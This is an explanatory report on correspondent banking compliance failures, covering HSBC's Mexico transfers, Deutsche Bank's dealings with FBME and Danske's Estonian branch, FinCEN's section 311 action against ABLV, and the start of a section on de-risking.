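Monitoring the exempt transfers would have made the backlog worse. They made up more than two-thirds of the total, so if they had set off alerts at the same rate as the rest, the bank would have had at least 39,000 alerts a month. The number would probably have been lower, because the exempt countries were supposed to be safer. Still, better monitoring settings would have helped little without more reviewers.

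In December 2012 HSBC agreed to forfeit $1.256 billion, made up of the $881 million in laundered money and $375 million for breaches of sanctions. These breaches included removing names from payment messages, as Lloyds and BNP Paribas had done. Further penalties brought the total HSBC paid to $1.9 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *HSBC Agrees to Pay $1.9 Billion To Resolve Money Laundering Case* (2012).

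The agreement with the US Department of Justice deferred prosecution for five years and put an outside monitor in the bank. Two of the four charges were for wilfully failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme and wilfully failing to perform due diligence on foreign banks' accounts. The other two concerned sanctions. None was for money laundering itself, so prosecutors didn't have to prove that anyone in New York knew about the drug money.

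### Deciding in advance what to examine

It was reasonable for HSBC Bank USA to rate countries by risk, because regulators want banks to concentrate on their riskiest customers. Its mistake was not to monitor payments from customers in low-risk countries at all. With the high thresholds in the table above, a bank would still catch half of the illicit payments for about a tenth of the work that medium thresholds require, whereas HSBC Bank USA's settings caught none of the illicit payments from HSBC Mexico.

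This also made a wrong rating hard to correct. Because CAMP skipped transfers from Mexico, it produced almost no alerts about them, and Mexico would have looked safe to anyone who judged by the number of alerts. Evidence that the rating was wrong had to come from outside the bank, and for years staff read that evidence without changing the rating.

Rating by country worked especially badly with nested banks because CAMP considered where the respondent was, not where its payments began. If a respondent in a standard-risk country opened accounts for ten banks in high-risk countries, all their payments would reach New York under the respondent's standard rating. The software would skip them, so it would raise no alert about the change in countries and volumes that should have revealed the nesting.

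Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's current guidelines, monitoring software should cover all of a bank's accounts and transactions, and auditors should examine the criteria that produce alerts. This is consistent with the FFIEC's view that reviewers need not look at every payment, because software can easily compare every payment with a profile, and the risk rating can determine how unusual a payment must be before a person looks at it.

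A bank could also have people check a random sample of the payments it considers safe. One per cent of the unmonitored transfers from HSBC Mexico would have been about 3,160 over more than three years, or roughly four per working day. But if one transfer in 1,000 was illicit, the sample would have included only about three illicit ones, and a payment to a New York exporter would not have looked strange on its own. Totalling payments by sender or recipient would probably have worked better.

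It is uncertain how much of the $881 million HSBC would have stopped with good monitoring. The cash was so unusual that even a simple comparison should have raised questions, but the wire transfers were much better disguised.

### Better monitoring

HSBC Bank USA spent $244 million fighting money laundering in 2011, about nine times as much as in 2009. By the time of the settlement, it had about 430 people reviewing alerts on wire transfers. It also had a new system that monitored every transfer and tracked the originator and beneficiary as well as the bank that sent it. According to the agreement with the US Department of Justice, this let the bank look at "its customer's customer".

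The bank also began to treat other HSBC companies like any outside customer, and to rate customers by their business, legal structure and use of products as well as their country. According to FinCEN, the bank did not have a system with enough capacity until April 2011, and needed another year to confirm that it worked.

Tracking both ends of a payment makes network analysis possible, in which software links payments that share a sender, recipient, address or account instead of judging each one separately. US investigators did something similar by hand in the HSBC case. They started from undercover accounts and from American businesses that had received suspicious money, and traced the transfers back to accounts at HSBC Mexico. Software might detect that dozens of unrelated Mexican accounts were paying the same few exporters. But to learn that the goods were going to Colombia, a bank would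 need shipping records, which it often doesn't have.

Networks often extend beyond a single bank. If a shell company sends $300,000 a month through each of five correspondents, each bank may see nothing unusual, but a shared database would show the $1.5 million total. Sharing could also expose schemes like BNP Paribas's use of satellite banks, in which one bank recorded the first half of a payment and another recorded the second. But privacy and secrecy laws may forbid sharing, and one bank's mistaken suspicion could lead all five to close an innocent customer's accounts.

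Banks use machine learning mainly to filter out false alerts. A bank trains a model on old alerts, treating the reviewers' decisions as correct, and the model ranks new alerts by how closely they resemble those that led to a suspicious activity report. Suppose the model discards 80% of the 9,999 false alerts in the example above, along with four of the 80 true ones. Reviewers would then have 76 true alerts among about 2,000 false ones, or one in 27 instead of one in 126, and could spend about five times as long on each alert.

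Measuring how many illicit payments such a model misses is much harder, because nobody has a full list of them. A bank can check whether the model would have caught old cases, but only those the bank already knew about. HSBC Bank USA's records from 2006 to 2009 contained hardly any reports about transfers from Mexico, so a model trained on them might have learned to rank those transfers as safe. To avoid this, a bank has to keep examining some of the payments that its model ranks lowest and add the results to the training data.

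## Deutsche Bank, Danske Estonia and FBME: warnings without enough action

A correspondent can use monitoring software to spot an unusual payment, but it has to ask the respondent why the customer made it. Deutsche Bank spent years questioning two of its riskiest respondents, FBME Bank and the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, and cleared more than $885 billion for them in New York. It stopped serving FBME only after the US Treasury intervened, and it kept serving Danske's branch for five years after giving it the worst possible risk score.

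### Asking about a payment

A request for information usually starts with an alert, but the Wolfsberg Group's *Transaction Monitoring Request for Information Best Practice Guidance* (2022) lists other triggers, such as a review of the whole account or a referral from the correspondent's own staff. Under this guidance, the correspondent should first search its own files and public sources. It should send any request only to its direct customer, even if the payment came from a nested bank.

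FATF's suggested questions include whether the respondent rates the customer as high risk, what goods the payment is for and whether the account is still open. The Wolfsberg Group also asks why the customer keeps an account outside its home country, a question that mattered a great deal in Estonia.

Respondents generally get 10 to 30 business days to answer. Suppose the New York bank asks about the boatyard while the boatyard is buying six engines a week at $40,000 each, and the regional bank needs all 30 days to get an answer from the savings bank. In that time, the boatyard sends another $1.44 million through New York to pay for 36 more engines.

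If secrecy or privacy law prevents an answer, the Wolfsberg Group expects the respondent to explain the legal obstacle and confirm that it has itself reviewed the customer. The correspondent then has to rely on the respondent's word again.

If the respondent answers poorly or not at all, the correspondent can report the payment, tell the respondent to stop sending that customer's payments until it explains them, limit the services it offers, or close the account. FATF requires closure when a correspondent cannot manage the risk, but first wants it to consider the milder steps and tell the respondent's senior managers what has to change.

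### FBME and the owner it would not name

FBME began in Cyprus in 1982 and incorporated in the Cayman Islands four years later. After the September 11 attacks, the Cayman Islands began to require banks to have a real office there, and FBME moved its registration to Tanzania instead. This history comes from the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order Under New York Banking Law §§ 39 and 44* (2020), a settlement with Deutsche Bank.

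Deutsche Bank inherited an FBME account when it bought the American bank Bankers Trust in 1999, but the business became active only when Cyprus joined the European Union in 2004. A year later, Deutsche Bank noted that FBME's compliance officer had two staff and that FBME still monitored payments partly by hand. It gave FBME a high risk score of eight out of ten. The committee that set the score knew that other banks had linked FBME to money laundering for Russian organised crime. It also knew that Cyprus's central bank considered FBME's controls excellent, which helped justify keeping the account.

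In March 2007 a Deutsche Bank official asked FBME about an offshore company among its clients. FBME replied that it had identified the owner but could not share the information without a court order, because Cypriot law protected client confidentiality. Three years later Deutsche Bank flagged another payment involving the company, noted that it had asked about the company before, and kept the FBME account open. The US government later determined that the owner was a Russian businessman with ties to a Syrian research facility that developed non-conventional weapons.

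FBME may have been right about Cypriot law, but no secrecy law would have prevented Deutsche Bank from refusing to handle the company's payments until it learned who owned the company.

From 2008 onwards, Deutsche Bank identified 826 suspicious transactions that mentioned FBME. In all, it cleared 478,379 payments for FBME, worth more than $618 billion. On 15 July 2014 FinCEN named FBME a primary money laundering concern under section 311, and within three days Deutsche Bank decided to end the relationship. By then it was the largest of the few Western banks still serving FBME. JPMorgan Chase had stopped in the 2000s, according to Berthelsen (2020).

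### Danske Estonia's rising risk score

Danske Bank bought the Finnish bank Sampo in 2007 and acquired its Estonian business, which became a Danske branch the next year. Deutsche Bank opened a dollar account for it in October 2007, again with a risk score of eight. The consent order shows how its concern grew:

| Date | What worried Deutsche Bank | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | More alerts about non-resident customers with Russian links | Met branch staff, who assured it that the branch was moving away from such customers |
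| July 2009 | Continuing money laundering risk | Trained branch staff in US rules |
| November 2009 | No improvement | Raised the score to nine |
| September 2010 | Still too little improvement, and police inquiries about customers | Raised the score to ten, the maximum |
| April 2011 | The number of investigations into customers | Warned that it might close the account |
| November 2013 | More suspicious transactions, and a branch that was "not cooperative enough" | Kept the account |
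| October 2015 | The same customers | Closed the account |

Deutsche Bank came closest to closing the account in November 2013. After visiting the branch, one of its compliance directors concluded in a draft memo that there was a "basis for closure". He or she also proposed limiting the account to payments by customers who lived in Estonia. The director apparently never sent the memo to anyone while the account was open. Two weeks later, the director argued at a meeting for keeping the relationship and reducing the risk. Deutsche Bank agreed, partly because it valued its worldwide business with Danske and partly because it believed it could control the risk.

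As far as anyone knows, the senior managers never saw the memo. The director's later advice, from September 2014, was to close the account if the situation got worse, but nobody had defined "worse" for a respondent that already had the maximum score. A commentary in NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, therefore oversimplifies when it blames the managers for ignoring solid advice from experienced compliance staff.

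Deutsche Bank's policies did not specify what risk score or how many suspicious transactions should lead the bank to restrict or close an account. For at least part of the time, they also gave staff no practical instructions for finding out whether other foreign banks were using a respondent's account.

Between 2007 and 2015, Deutsche Bank cleared 1,638,844 payments for Danske Bank's Estonian branch, worth more than $267 billion. At least $150 billion came from Russia and other former Soviet states. In July 2020 Deutsche Bank agreed to pay New York $150 million, but the penalty also covered its dealings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and the regulator did not divide the amount between the two matters. In July 2023 the Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* imposed $46.2 million specifically for the Danske relationship, or about 17 cents for every $1,000 that Deutsche Bank had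 cleared.

### Inside the Estonian branch

The fullest public account of the branch is Bruun & Hjejle's *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank’s Estonian branch* (2018). Danske commissioned the report. Bruun & Hjejle, a Danish law firm, also advised the bank on other matters, so it did not call its investigation impartial.

Between 2007 and 2015, about 10,000 non-resident customers, many from Russia and other former Soviet states, moved roughly €200 billion through Danske Bank's Estonian branch. In 2013 they brought in 99% of the branch's profit before credit losses. Danske had planned to put the branch on the group's computer system, which would have let head office in Copenhagen monitor its payments, but decided in 2008 that this would cost too much.

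Some of the branch's customers were unregulated firms that moved money for their own clients. The branch did not know who these clients were, so its position was like that of a correspondent bank with nested banks. Deutsche Bank, in New York, was one step further from the clients.

Danske had an early warning in June 2007, when Russia's central bank wrote that the Estonian bank's customers were making transactions of "doubtful origin" worth billions of roubles a month. Danske assured the Danish regulator that all was well. In December 2013 a senior employee in Estonia began emailing managers about shell companies and false documents, and described "a near total process failure". According to the Department of Justice, some British companies moved millions of dollars through the branch while reporting no income to Britain's company register.

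Danske's auditors confirmed the main allegations within days of starting work. The bank then hired an outside firm to investigate, cancelled the contract, and did not tell its US correspondents about the allegations. Between 2014 and 2016, it moved about another $40 billion through the United States for the non-resident customers. Danske now accepts that it "reacted too late and too slowly".

### When each correspondent left

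In Danske's guilty plea, prosecutors described three American correspondents without naming them. U.S. Bank 2 stopped handling the branch's payments in 2015, which fits Deutsche Bank. U.S. Bank 1 stopped doing so in 2013 and was probably JPMorgan, since Berthelsen reported that JPMorgan had dropped Danske years before Deutsche Bank did. U.S. Bank 3 opened an account based on false questionnaires.

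| Correspondent | When it left | What it knew by then | What Danske had not told it |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Bank 1 | Agreed in August 2013 to close the account within 90 days | Some customers were shell companies, and others acted for unknown clients | Owners it had complained about were still customers |
| Deutsche Bank | October 2015 | The branch had been at maximum risk since 2010, with little improvement | A whistleblower and auditors had found the controls had failed |
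| U.S. Bank 3 | Still processing payments when Danske closed the non-resident business in January 2016 | Shell companies were hiding Russian owners | Why U.S. Bank 1 had left, and what the auditors had found |

In 2008, staff at Danske's Estonian branch admitted that when U.S. Bank 1 asked about a client, they sometimes advised the client to split its business between two or three companies to avoid the U.S. bank's monitoring. When U.S. Bank 1 objected, Danske's managers claimed that splitting the business made it more transparent.

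In December 2011, U.S. Bank 1 asked the branch about a shell company that seemed to be dealing with sanctioned parties, and for any information on related companies. A branch employee answered that there was none, although the owner had three other accounts there. Two months later, U.S. Bank 1 told the branch to stop sending the company's payments. The employee replied that the company no longer had an account, which was true, but the owner was still using the other three. Asking about one company is therefore of limited use unless the respondent must also disclose what else its owner controls.

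Deutsche Bank stayed two years longer than U.S. Bank 1, but not for lack of information. It had given the branch the worst possible score nearly three years before U.S. Bank 1 left. U.S. Bank 3 handled only about $3.8 billion for the non-resident customers in total, so most of the $40 billion that Danske sent through the United States from 2014 onwards probably went through Deutsche Bank.

U.S. Bank 1's departure did less good than it might have, because the bank let Danske close the account voluntarily to protect the bank's own relationship with the Danish parent. Danske then told U.S. Bank 3 that it only wanted to use fewer payment providers. A manager at U.S. Bank 3 later said it would have been important to know the real reason.

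When Deutsche Bank left, Danske rerouted the branch's remaining dollar payments to U.S. Bank 3, even though that bank had already told Danske not to send it payments for shell companies. The rerouted payments included more than $200 million for non-resident customers.

Even so, losing Deutsche Bank as its dollar correspondent seems to have mattered. In early 2015 the branch still planned to keep most of its non-resident customers. According to Bruun & Hjejle, it began closing that business in earnest only in the second half of the year, after Deutsche Bank had ended the relationship and the Estonian regulator had stepped in.

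### Whether the payments alone revealed the problem

The totals at Danske's branch in Estonia, a country of about 1.3 million people, were so large that it can seem anyone who saw them should have known something was wrong. Eesti Pank, Estonia's central bank, published figures in 2018 showing that Danske had handled a large share of the country's cross-border payments. At the peak in 2013, up to $30 billion of non-resident money passed through the branch, according to consultants' findings reported in bne IntelliNews' *New report alleges Danske Bank’s Estonian branch handled up to €26bn* (2018).

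The money also moved fast. A flow of €200 billion over nine years is about €22 billion a year, while customers' deposits were only €1 billion at the end of 2014. With deposits at that level, the average euro would have left after about 17 days. A correspondent cannot see deposits, but it can ask for the total, and a ratio like this would be a good reason to ask what the accounts were for.

But one would expect large, fast flows from a branch that specialised in payments for foreign companies. Baltic banks had served Russian customers since the 1990s. Deutsche Bank's relationship manager argued that people living under "corrupt and rapacious" governments had good reasons to keep their money abroad. Some surely did, but no one could tell which ones from the size of the flows.

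The later investigation is a better test. By September 2018, Bruun & Hjejle's investigators had examined about 6,200 customers, starting with those who looked riskiest, and considered almost all of them suspicious. In about 3,500 cases, the main reason was that the customer shared an address or other detail with other suspicious customers. In another 1,700, it was that the customer's payments did not match the revenue in its public accounts.

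Deutsche Bank could have done some of this work from New York. Payment messages are supposed to include the originator's address, so software could have listed companies that shared an address. An analyst could then have looked up the accounts of the largest British companies on the list. This would have taken days and required no customer files from Estonia.

Deutsche Bank's own monitoring identified only 340 suspicious transactions linked to the branch between 2007 and 2015, about one payment in 4,800. The regulator called this a high number, but Bruun & Hjejle expects that "a large part" of the non-resident customers' payments were suspicious. If that is even roughly right, Deutsche Bank missed nearly all the suspicious payments.

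The payments alone justified much closer scrutiny of the branch, and together with public records they would have cast doubt on many individual customers. But even with the branch's own files and payment records, the investigators could not establish whether any customer had laundered money, because that depends on where the money came from before it reached Estonia.

### Reporting a customer and keeping the account

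A correspondent that files a suspicious activity report spends some staff time, but if it closes the respondent's account, it loses the fees from every payment and perhaps other business with the respondent's parent. A bank that considers only its own interests may therefore report suspicious payments and keep processing them.

A serious defence of this is that the law requires a bank to report suspicions, not to decide who is guilty, and that investigators can question people and exchange information with foreign authorities in ways that a bank cannot. Closing an account may also warn the customer and send the money to another bank, where investigators have to find it again. When U.S. Bank 1 left, for example, Danske moved to a correspondent that knew less.

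The defence works better for a single customer than for a whole respondent. Police following a few shell companies may want those accounts to stay open, but they are unlikely to need a correspondent to clear $267 billion. They can also ask the bank to keep an account open. The consent order mentions no such request to Deutsche Bank, although one might have been confidential.

German prosecutors closed their investigation of Deutsche Bank's role in the Danske case for lack of evidence, but fined the bank €13.5 million for filing suspicious activity reports late between 2010 and 2015, according to the law firm Willkie (2020).

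Closing a suspicious client's account without reporting the client is no better, because the client can open an account elsewhere and the authorities don't learn of the suspicion. Estonia's regulator found that Danske's branch had asked some suspicious clients to leave when the law required the branch to report them.

The unsent memo contained a sensible compromise between only reporting and closing the account, in which Deutsche Bank would process payments for people and companies in Estonia and refuse the rest. An Estonian boatyard could still have bought engines from Ohio, while the non-resident customers would have lost their main way to make dollar payments. If the branch had then hidden where its customers lived, Deutsche Bank would have had a clear reason to close the account.

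A written rule might have forced the decision earlier. For example, it could bar any respondent that spends a year at the maximum score from sending payments for non-residents until it improves. That rule would have barred Danske's branch from sending them in September 2011.

Such a rule should depend on whether the respondent answers questions and fixes its controls, not on how many suspicious activity reports the correspondent has filed. The Federal Reserve cited the many reports on the branch's clients as one of the warnings that Deutsche Bank had failed to act on. That was fair, but if a correspondent had to close an account after a certain number of reports, employees who wanted to keep a profitable respondent would have a reason to file fewer.

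## ABLV Bank: cutting off a bank that had no direct US account

When a US bank closes a respondent's account, the respondent can regain access to the US banking system through another foreign bank's account. ABLV Bank, in Riga, Latvia, did this after several US banks closed its accounts. By early 2018 it had no US accounts left, yet its customers were still making dollar payments. In February 2018 the US Treasury proposed a rule to cut off this indirect access too. ABLV collapsed within days, and the rule never took effect.

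### The power to cut off a foreign bank

Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act lets the Treasury give orders to the US banks that handle a foreign bank's dollars, even though it can't inspect a bank in Riga or take away its licence. According to FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Against ABLV Bank, AS* (2018), the Treasury has delegated this power to FinCEN. FinCEN must first find "reasonable grounds" for concluding that the foreign bank is "of primary money laundering concern". It must consult the Secretary of State and the Attorney General, and it may consider factors such as how much criminals use the bank and how much of the bank's business is legitimate.

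FinCEN can then impose one or more of five special measures on US banks. Cooley's *FinCEN’s NPRM Signals an Expanded Use of Section 311*, a law firm's note, lists them. US banks may have to:

1. keep records of certain transactions and report them
2. collect information on who really owns certain accounts
3. collect information on certain payable-through accounts
4. collect information on certain correspondent accounts
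5. refuse to hold correspondent or payable-through accounts for the foreign bank, or hold them only on conditions

Under the statute, the fourth measure can require a US bank to identify the foreign bank's customers whose payments pass through the account. This is close to a duty to know the customer's customer, but it applies only where FinCEN has imposed the measure.

In ABLV's case FinCEN chose a complete ban under the fifth measure, which it published as a proposed rule, along with its finding, for comment. US banks have to obey such a ban only after FinCEN issues a final rule. Until then they may legally keep handling the foreign bank's payments, even though FinCEN has publicly said that the bank launders money.

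### What FinCEN found at ABLV

ABLV was Latvia's second-largest bank in March 2017, with assets of about $4.6 billion. It was also the largest of the Latvian banks that specialised in foreign customers, many of them companies controlled from former Soviet states. FinCEN concluded that ABLV's executives, shareholders and employees had made money laundering "a pillar of the bank's business practices".

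| Finding | What FinCEN disclosed |
|---|---|
| Risky customers | ABLV itself rated 90% of its customers as high-risk, and most of those were shell companies in places with strict corporate secrecy |
| Large flows | Shell companies moved tens of billions of dollars through ABLV from 2012 into 2017 |
| Corruption | Serhiy Kurchenko, a Ukrainian businessman whom the US later put under sanctions, moved billions through ABLV, which had at least nine shell company accounts linked to him |
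| Bank theft in Moldova | Offshore entities with ABLV accounts made loans that helped criminals take over three Moldovan banks, from which more than $1 billion disappeared |
| North Korea | ABLV handled payments for parties connected to five North Korean entities under sanctions, and handled some payments related to North Korea after announcing a "No Tolerance" policy in summer 2017 |
| Bribery | Executives bribed Latvian officials through 2017 to protect the business |
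| Unanswered questions | ABLV "frequently" failed to reply when other financial institutions asked about its payments |

FinCEN relied partly on non-public information and published exhibits only for its public sources, so outsiders could check only some of these findings.

The first finding is among the more solid because it rests on the bank's own ratings. A bank with these ratings has to do extra checks on nine out of ten customers. FinCEN found that ABLV did not check a number of its customers adequately and kept fraudulent documents in some of their files. A high-risk customer is not necessarily a criminal, and FinCEN accepted that banking for non-residents is not suspicious in itself.

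The bribery finding, one of the gravest accusations in the notice, is much harder to assess because FinCEN named no official, gave no sum, and specified only the year. FinCEN also didn't state how much money the North Korean payments involved.

ABLV rejected all the accusations, according to The Baltic Times' *More than EUR 2.4 million in ABLV Bank declared as laundered*.

### Why closing its accounts had not worked

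ABLV held dollars at foreign banks that had correspondent accounts in the United States. FinCEN found that many US institutions were still processing payments for ABLV through those accounts.

Suppose the New York bank in the boatyard example closes ABLV's account because ABLV does not answer its questions. ABLV then opens a dollar account at the regional bank, and one of ABLV's shell company customers sends $200,000 to a supplier in China. The payment still passes through the New York bank, but now through the regional bank's account.

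The New York bank is worse off than before it closed ABLV's account. It can no longer question ABLV directly, and the only account it can close in response to ABLV's silence is the regional bank's, which the boatyard also depends on. It could instead tell the regional bank to stop sending ABLV's payments, but ABLV could then move to another respondent.

The New York bank may also not know that ABLV has regained access, because it does not have to ask respondents with ordinary licences which banks they serve.

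FinCEN's finding against ABLV was public, so every US correspondent and every respondent learned of the accusations at the same time. When U.S. Bank 1 quietly closed the account of Danske's Estonian branch, by contrast, Danske could mislead the next correspondent about the reason.

### How the ban would have worked

The proposed rule barred US banks from holding an account for ABLV, which on its own would have changed nothing. To close the indirect route, it also required each US bank to:

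1. notify any respondent that it knew, or had reason to believe, was serving ABLV that the respondent must not let ABLV use its US account
2. take reasonable steps to find ABLV's payments in its foreign correspondent accounts, using the records it already kept
3. investigate and block any such use, and close the respondent's account if necessary

The notice to respondents could be a short letter or email, and FinCEN supplied the wording. It warned that the US bank would have to act if it found any ABLV payments, possibly by "terminating your account". FinCEN estimated that the work would take each of 5,787 US institutions about an hour a year.

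Correspondents often don't know which nested banks a respondent serves, so a US bank might not have known which respondents the notice requirement covered. But it could search its old payment messages for ABLV's name and write to every respondent that had sent a message containing it. If the respondents had been honest in their messages, this would have found most of those serving ABLV within a day or so.

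The threat would have led most banks to drop ABLV, because ABLV's business was worth far less to them than their access to dollars. Suppose the regional bank earns $500,000 a year from ABLV and $10 million from all its other dollar business. If losing the New York account would cost it one year of that other income, it gains by secretly keeping ABLV only if the chance of being caught that year is below 5%.

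The rule did not require respondents to reply, and FinCEN said explicitly that it did not expect US banks to obtain a certificate from them promising to keep ABLV out. This saved a great deal of paperwork, but a certificate would have been useful against a dishonest respondent. Danske pleaded guilty to fraud because of what it had told its US correspondents, and a respondent that only receives a letter has made no statement that could support such a charge.

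The screening also had a limit. FinCEN expected US banks to catch a payment that "on its face" listed ABLV as the sender's or recipient's bank, or that mentioned ABLV in some other way their normal software could detect. For the payment to China, the result depends on what the regional bank and ABLV's customer do:

| What happens | What the New York bank sees | Would screening stop the payment? |
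|---|---|---|
| The regional bank passes on all the details | ABLV as the sender's bank | Yes |
| The regional bank strips out ABLV's name | The shell company, with the regional bank as its bank | No |
| ABLV moves its dollars to a savings bank that uses the regional bank | ABLV, but only if both banks pass on its name | Perhaps |
| The shell company leaves ABLV and opens an account directly at the regional bank | The shell company and its new bank | No, and the rule would not forbid the payment |

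The rule covered ABLV and its branches and subsidiaries but not its customers, who could move their money to another bank with lax checks. Banning one bank therefore removes people who help launderers, along with their contacts and methods, but the launderers can look for help elsewhere.

FinCEN considered the milder measures but rejected them, arguing that extra records would not protect against a bank whose payments were designed to hide their true nature. This argument is persuasive if ABLV was forging documents, because a US bank that demanded more information would have received more forgeries.

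### From announcement to liquidation

ABLV had 60 days from publication to comment on the proposal, but regulators stopped its payments after three days. The dates below come from FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Against ABLV Bank, AS* (2024), its notice withdrawing the case, and The Baltic Times' *Regional Court upholds ruling on more than EUR 2.4 million*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
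| 16 February 2018 | FinCEN published its finding and the proposed ban |
| 19 February | Latvia's regulator stopped all ABLV's payments on instructions from the European Central Bank |
| 23 February | The European Central Bank determined that ABLV and its Luxembourg subsidiary were failing or likely to fail |
| 24 February | Latvia's regulator found that depositors could not get their money |
| 17 April | The deadline for comments on the proposed ban passed |
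| 12 June | ABLV entered liquidation, which its shareholders had chosen in February |
| 11 July | The European Central Bank withdrew ABLV's licence |
| 27 September 2024 | FinCEN withdrew the finding and the proposal |

The immediate cause was a run. FinCEN cites the European Central Bank's explanation that depositors had abruptly withdrawn money and that ABLV was losing access to dollars. A bank keeps only part of its deposits in cash and puts the rest into loans and bonds. If it sells dollar bonds to pay its depositors, another bank has to receive the dollars for it. ABLV depended on foreign banks for this, and they could drop it without waiting for a final rule.

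ABLV may well have had enough assets to cover its debts. Its liquidation is still under way, and its report for March 2026 shows assets of €935.5 million against liabilities of €696.2 million (ABLV Bank, 2026). These figures come from eight years after the run, so they can't prove what the bank was worth in 2018, but they suggest that it ran out of cash rather than assets.

In 2018 FinCEN had expected a much milder effect on the bank's legitimate business. It noted that ABLV had accounts in euros, yen, sterling and two other currencies, and that a ban on US accounts would not stop it from using them. The text of the rule did allow this, but depositors who expected ABLV to fail, including those with lawful businesses, had no reason to leave their euros there.

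FinCEN withdrew the case because it decided that ABLV was no longer a concern, not because it had changed its mind about the bank's past conduct. ABLV had lost its licence and was in the late stages of a closely supervised liquidation. FinCEN also credited Latvia with reforms, beginning in April 2018 with a ban on most transactions with shell companies.

### Whether ABLV was treated fairly

The main objection to the procedure is that ABLV suffered the penalty before it could answer the charges. FinCEN needed only reasonable grounds, some of its evidence was secret, and the comment period could not help a bank that had already failed. Depositors also lost access to their money, whether or not they had done anything wrong.

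There are serious arguments for FinCEN's secrecy and speed. If it had warned ABLV in advance, launderers could have moved their money before it acted, and publishing all the evidence might have exposed informants. Section 311 is meant to protect US banks rather than punish foreign ones, and no foreign bank has a right to a dollar account. US banks had already closed ABLV's direct accounts without giving it a hearing.

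These arguments justify withholding the evidence from ABLV for a while, but they don't explain why only FinCEN should weigh it. An independent official could read the secret files before publication without warning the bank, and could ask, for example, what supported the claim about bribes. The review would add a few weeks to a case that had been building for years.

According to FinCEN, Latvian authorities later reviewed the bank's own records and found evidence that its owners and senior leadership were complicit in using it for money laundering. This is valuable support for FinCEN's central point, because the bank's records show far more than payment messages in New York do. But the finding appears only in a footnote to FinCEN's own notice. The notice does not describe the evidence, and the footnote does not mention the bribes or North Korea.

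The procedure could be bad even if every finding was correct. The run began because people believed FinCEN, and they would have believed it just as readily if it had been wrong. If ABLV had been innocent, FinCEN's withdrawal of its action six and a half years later would not have brought the bank back.

Even so, some Latvians who took part in the clean-up think outside pressure was necessary. Ilze Znotiņa, who used to run Latvia's financial intelligence unit, told Re:Baltica's *Cleaner, Smaller and Emptier* that "if it had been left to us, we would have done nothing." But Pēters Putniņš, who headed the bank regulator in 2018, would have preferred gradual changes that preserved viable business.

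The clean-up changed Latvian banking. Non-residents held around 40% of deposits before it and hold about 9% now, and the number of banks has fallen from 21 to 14. According to Re:Baltica, almost everyone involved now agrees that banks went too far in checking customers. Krišjānis Kariņš, the prime minister who launched the overhaul, later received a letter from Swedbank suggesting it might freeze his account until he explained his first salary payment from a new job.

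### The criminal case

In July 2022 Latvian prosecutors charged ABLV's co-owner and chief executive, Ernests Bernis, and seven others with laundering €2.1 billion through shell companies. One of the accused helped run a firm that set up and administered such companies, according to OCCRP's *Latvian Prosecutors Charge Bankers with Laundering 2.1B Euro* (2022). The Baltic Times' *Several former high-ranking ABLV Bank employees charged with laundering EUR 2.1 billion* reported that five of the accused were senior staff at ABLV and that the charges cover May 2010 to February 2018.

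The trial began in February 2023, and the defendants pleaded not guilty, according to The Baltic Times' *Bernis and other former ABLV Bank managers charged with tax evasion*. Latvia's Ministry of Finance dates the start of the proceedings to June 2023. In 2026 Re:Baltica reported that the trials were continuing and that nobody could predict when they would end. Judge Miķelis Zumbergs wrote in a May 2026 plan for the Economic Affairs Court, which is hearing the laundering case, that large criminal cases typically get stuck in court for years.

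New investigations are becoming rarer. In October 2026 Svens Kristjansons, head of the police department for economic crime, told LV portāls that work on the ABLV cases was gradually winding down (*Kristjansons*, 2026). He said that tracing money to its original source and proving who really owned it was the hardest part of laundering cases, and sometimes impossible.

Latvia can confiscate suspected criminal money through a separate procedure, without waiting for the main criminal investigation to finish. BB.lv's *The Court in Latvia Confiscated Nearly One Million Euros* (2026) reported that in May 2026 a court confiscated almost €1 million in a case involving accounts at ABLV and another bank, although the authorities had not established what crime had produced the money.

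Some customers have won their cases. *€700,000 Released*, a notice from one customer's law firm, Ellex, reports that in February 2026 an appeal court found that about €700,000 in the customer's ABLV account was not of criminal origin. The customer had still been unable to use the money while it was seized. Journalists can't easily judge how often this happens, because the courts hold the confiscation hearings in private.

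The laundering accusation against the people who ran ABLV remains unproven in court more than eight years after the bank failed. This is weak evidence of innocence because such trials move slowly, but nobody has yet tested the case against them as thoroughly as a verdict would require.

### Later cases

Some proposals under section 311 do become final rules. FinCEN proposed to cut off Huione Group, a Cambodian financial company, in May 2025 and issued the final rule that October.

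The case of the Swiss bank MBaer moved about as quickly as the one in Riga. FinCEN announced its finding on 26 February 2026 and published it on 2 March as *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding MBaer Merchant Bank AG* (2026). Debevoise's *FinCEN Proposes Cutting Off Swiss Bank MBaer’s U.S. Financial System Access* (2026) describes it as the first use of these measures against a Swiss bank, over services to Venezuelan, Russian and Iranian criminals and sanctions evaders. As with ABLV, US banks would have to refuse MBaer accounts and take reasonable steps not to process its payments through anyone else's accounts, according to Money Laundering News' *FinCEN Targets MBaer with Most Severe Section 311 Measure* (2026).

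Shortly after the announcement, Switzerland's regulator said it had withdrawn MBaer's licence and would wind up the bank. But the regulator had just completed its own enforcement case, which found "serious, systematic shortcomings" in MBaer's controls, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN's 311 Action Targets Swiss MBaer and High-Risk Financial Crime* (2026). Latvia's regulator, by contrast, had fined ABLV and reprimanded a board member in May 2016, then let the bank keep operating until the run.

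## The closing of correspondent accounts since 2011

FinCEN accused ABLV publicly and gave its reasons. Most banks that lose a correspondent account never face such an accusation, and some have done nothing wrong. Between 2011 and 2022, the number of active correspondent relationships worldwide fell by about a third, and some of the steepest falls were in small, remote countries.

### Closing one account and leaving a whole country

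De-risking means dropping whole countries or classes of customer, rather than closing one bad account. Deutsche Bank was not de-risking when it dropped Danske's Estonian branch in 2015, because it had eight years of evidence about that branch. It would have been de-risking if it had closed the accounts of every bank in Estonia, including those it had no complaint about.

One test is whether the correspondent would have kept the account if the same respondent, with the same customers and controls, had been in another country. Outsiders can rarely apply it, because correspondents seldom publish their reasons and often have several. A correspondent may leave a country because it earns too little there, possibly because checks on that country's banks have become expensive.

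### What the payment messages show

The best figures come from SWIFT payment messages, which the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI) used to count banks' foreign correspondents. CPMI (2023) covers more than 200 countries and territories and counts a correspondent as active if it sent or received at least one message in the year.

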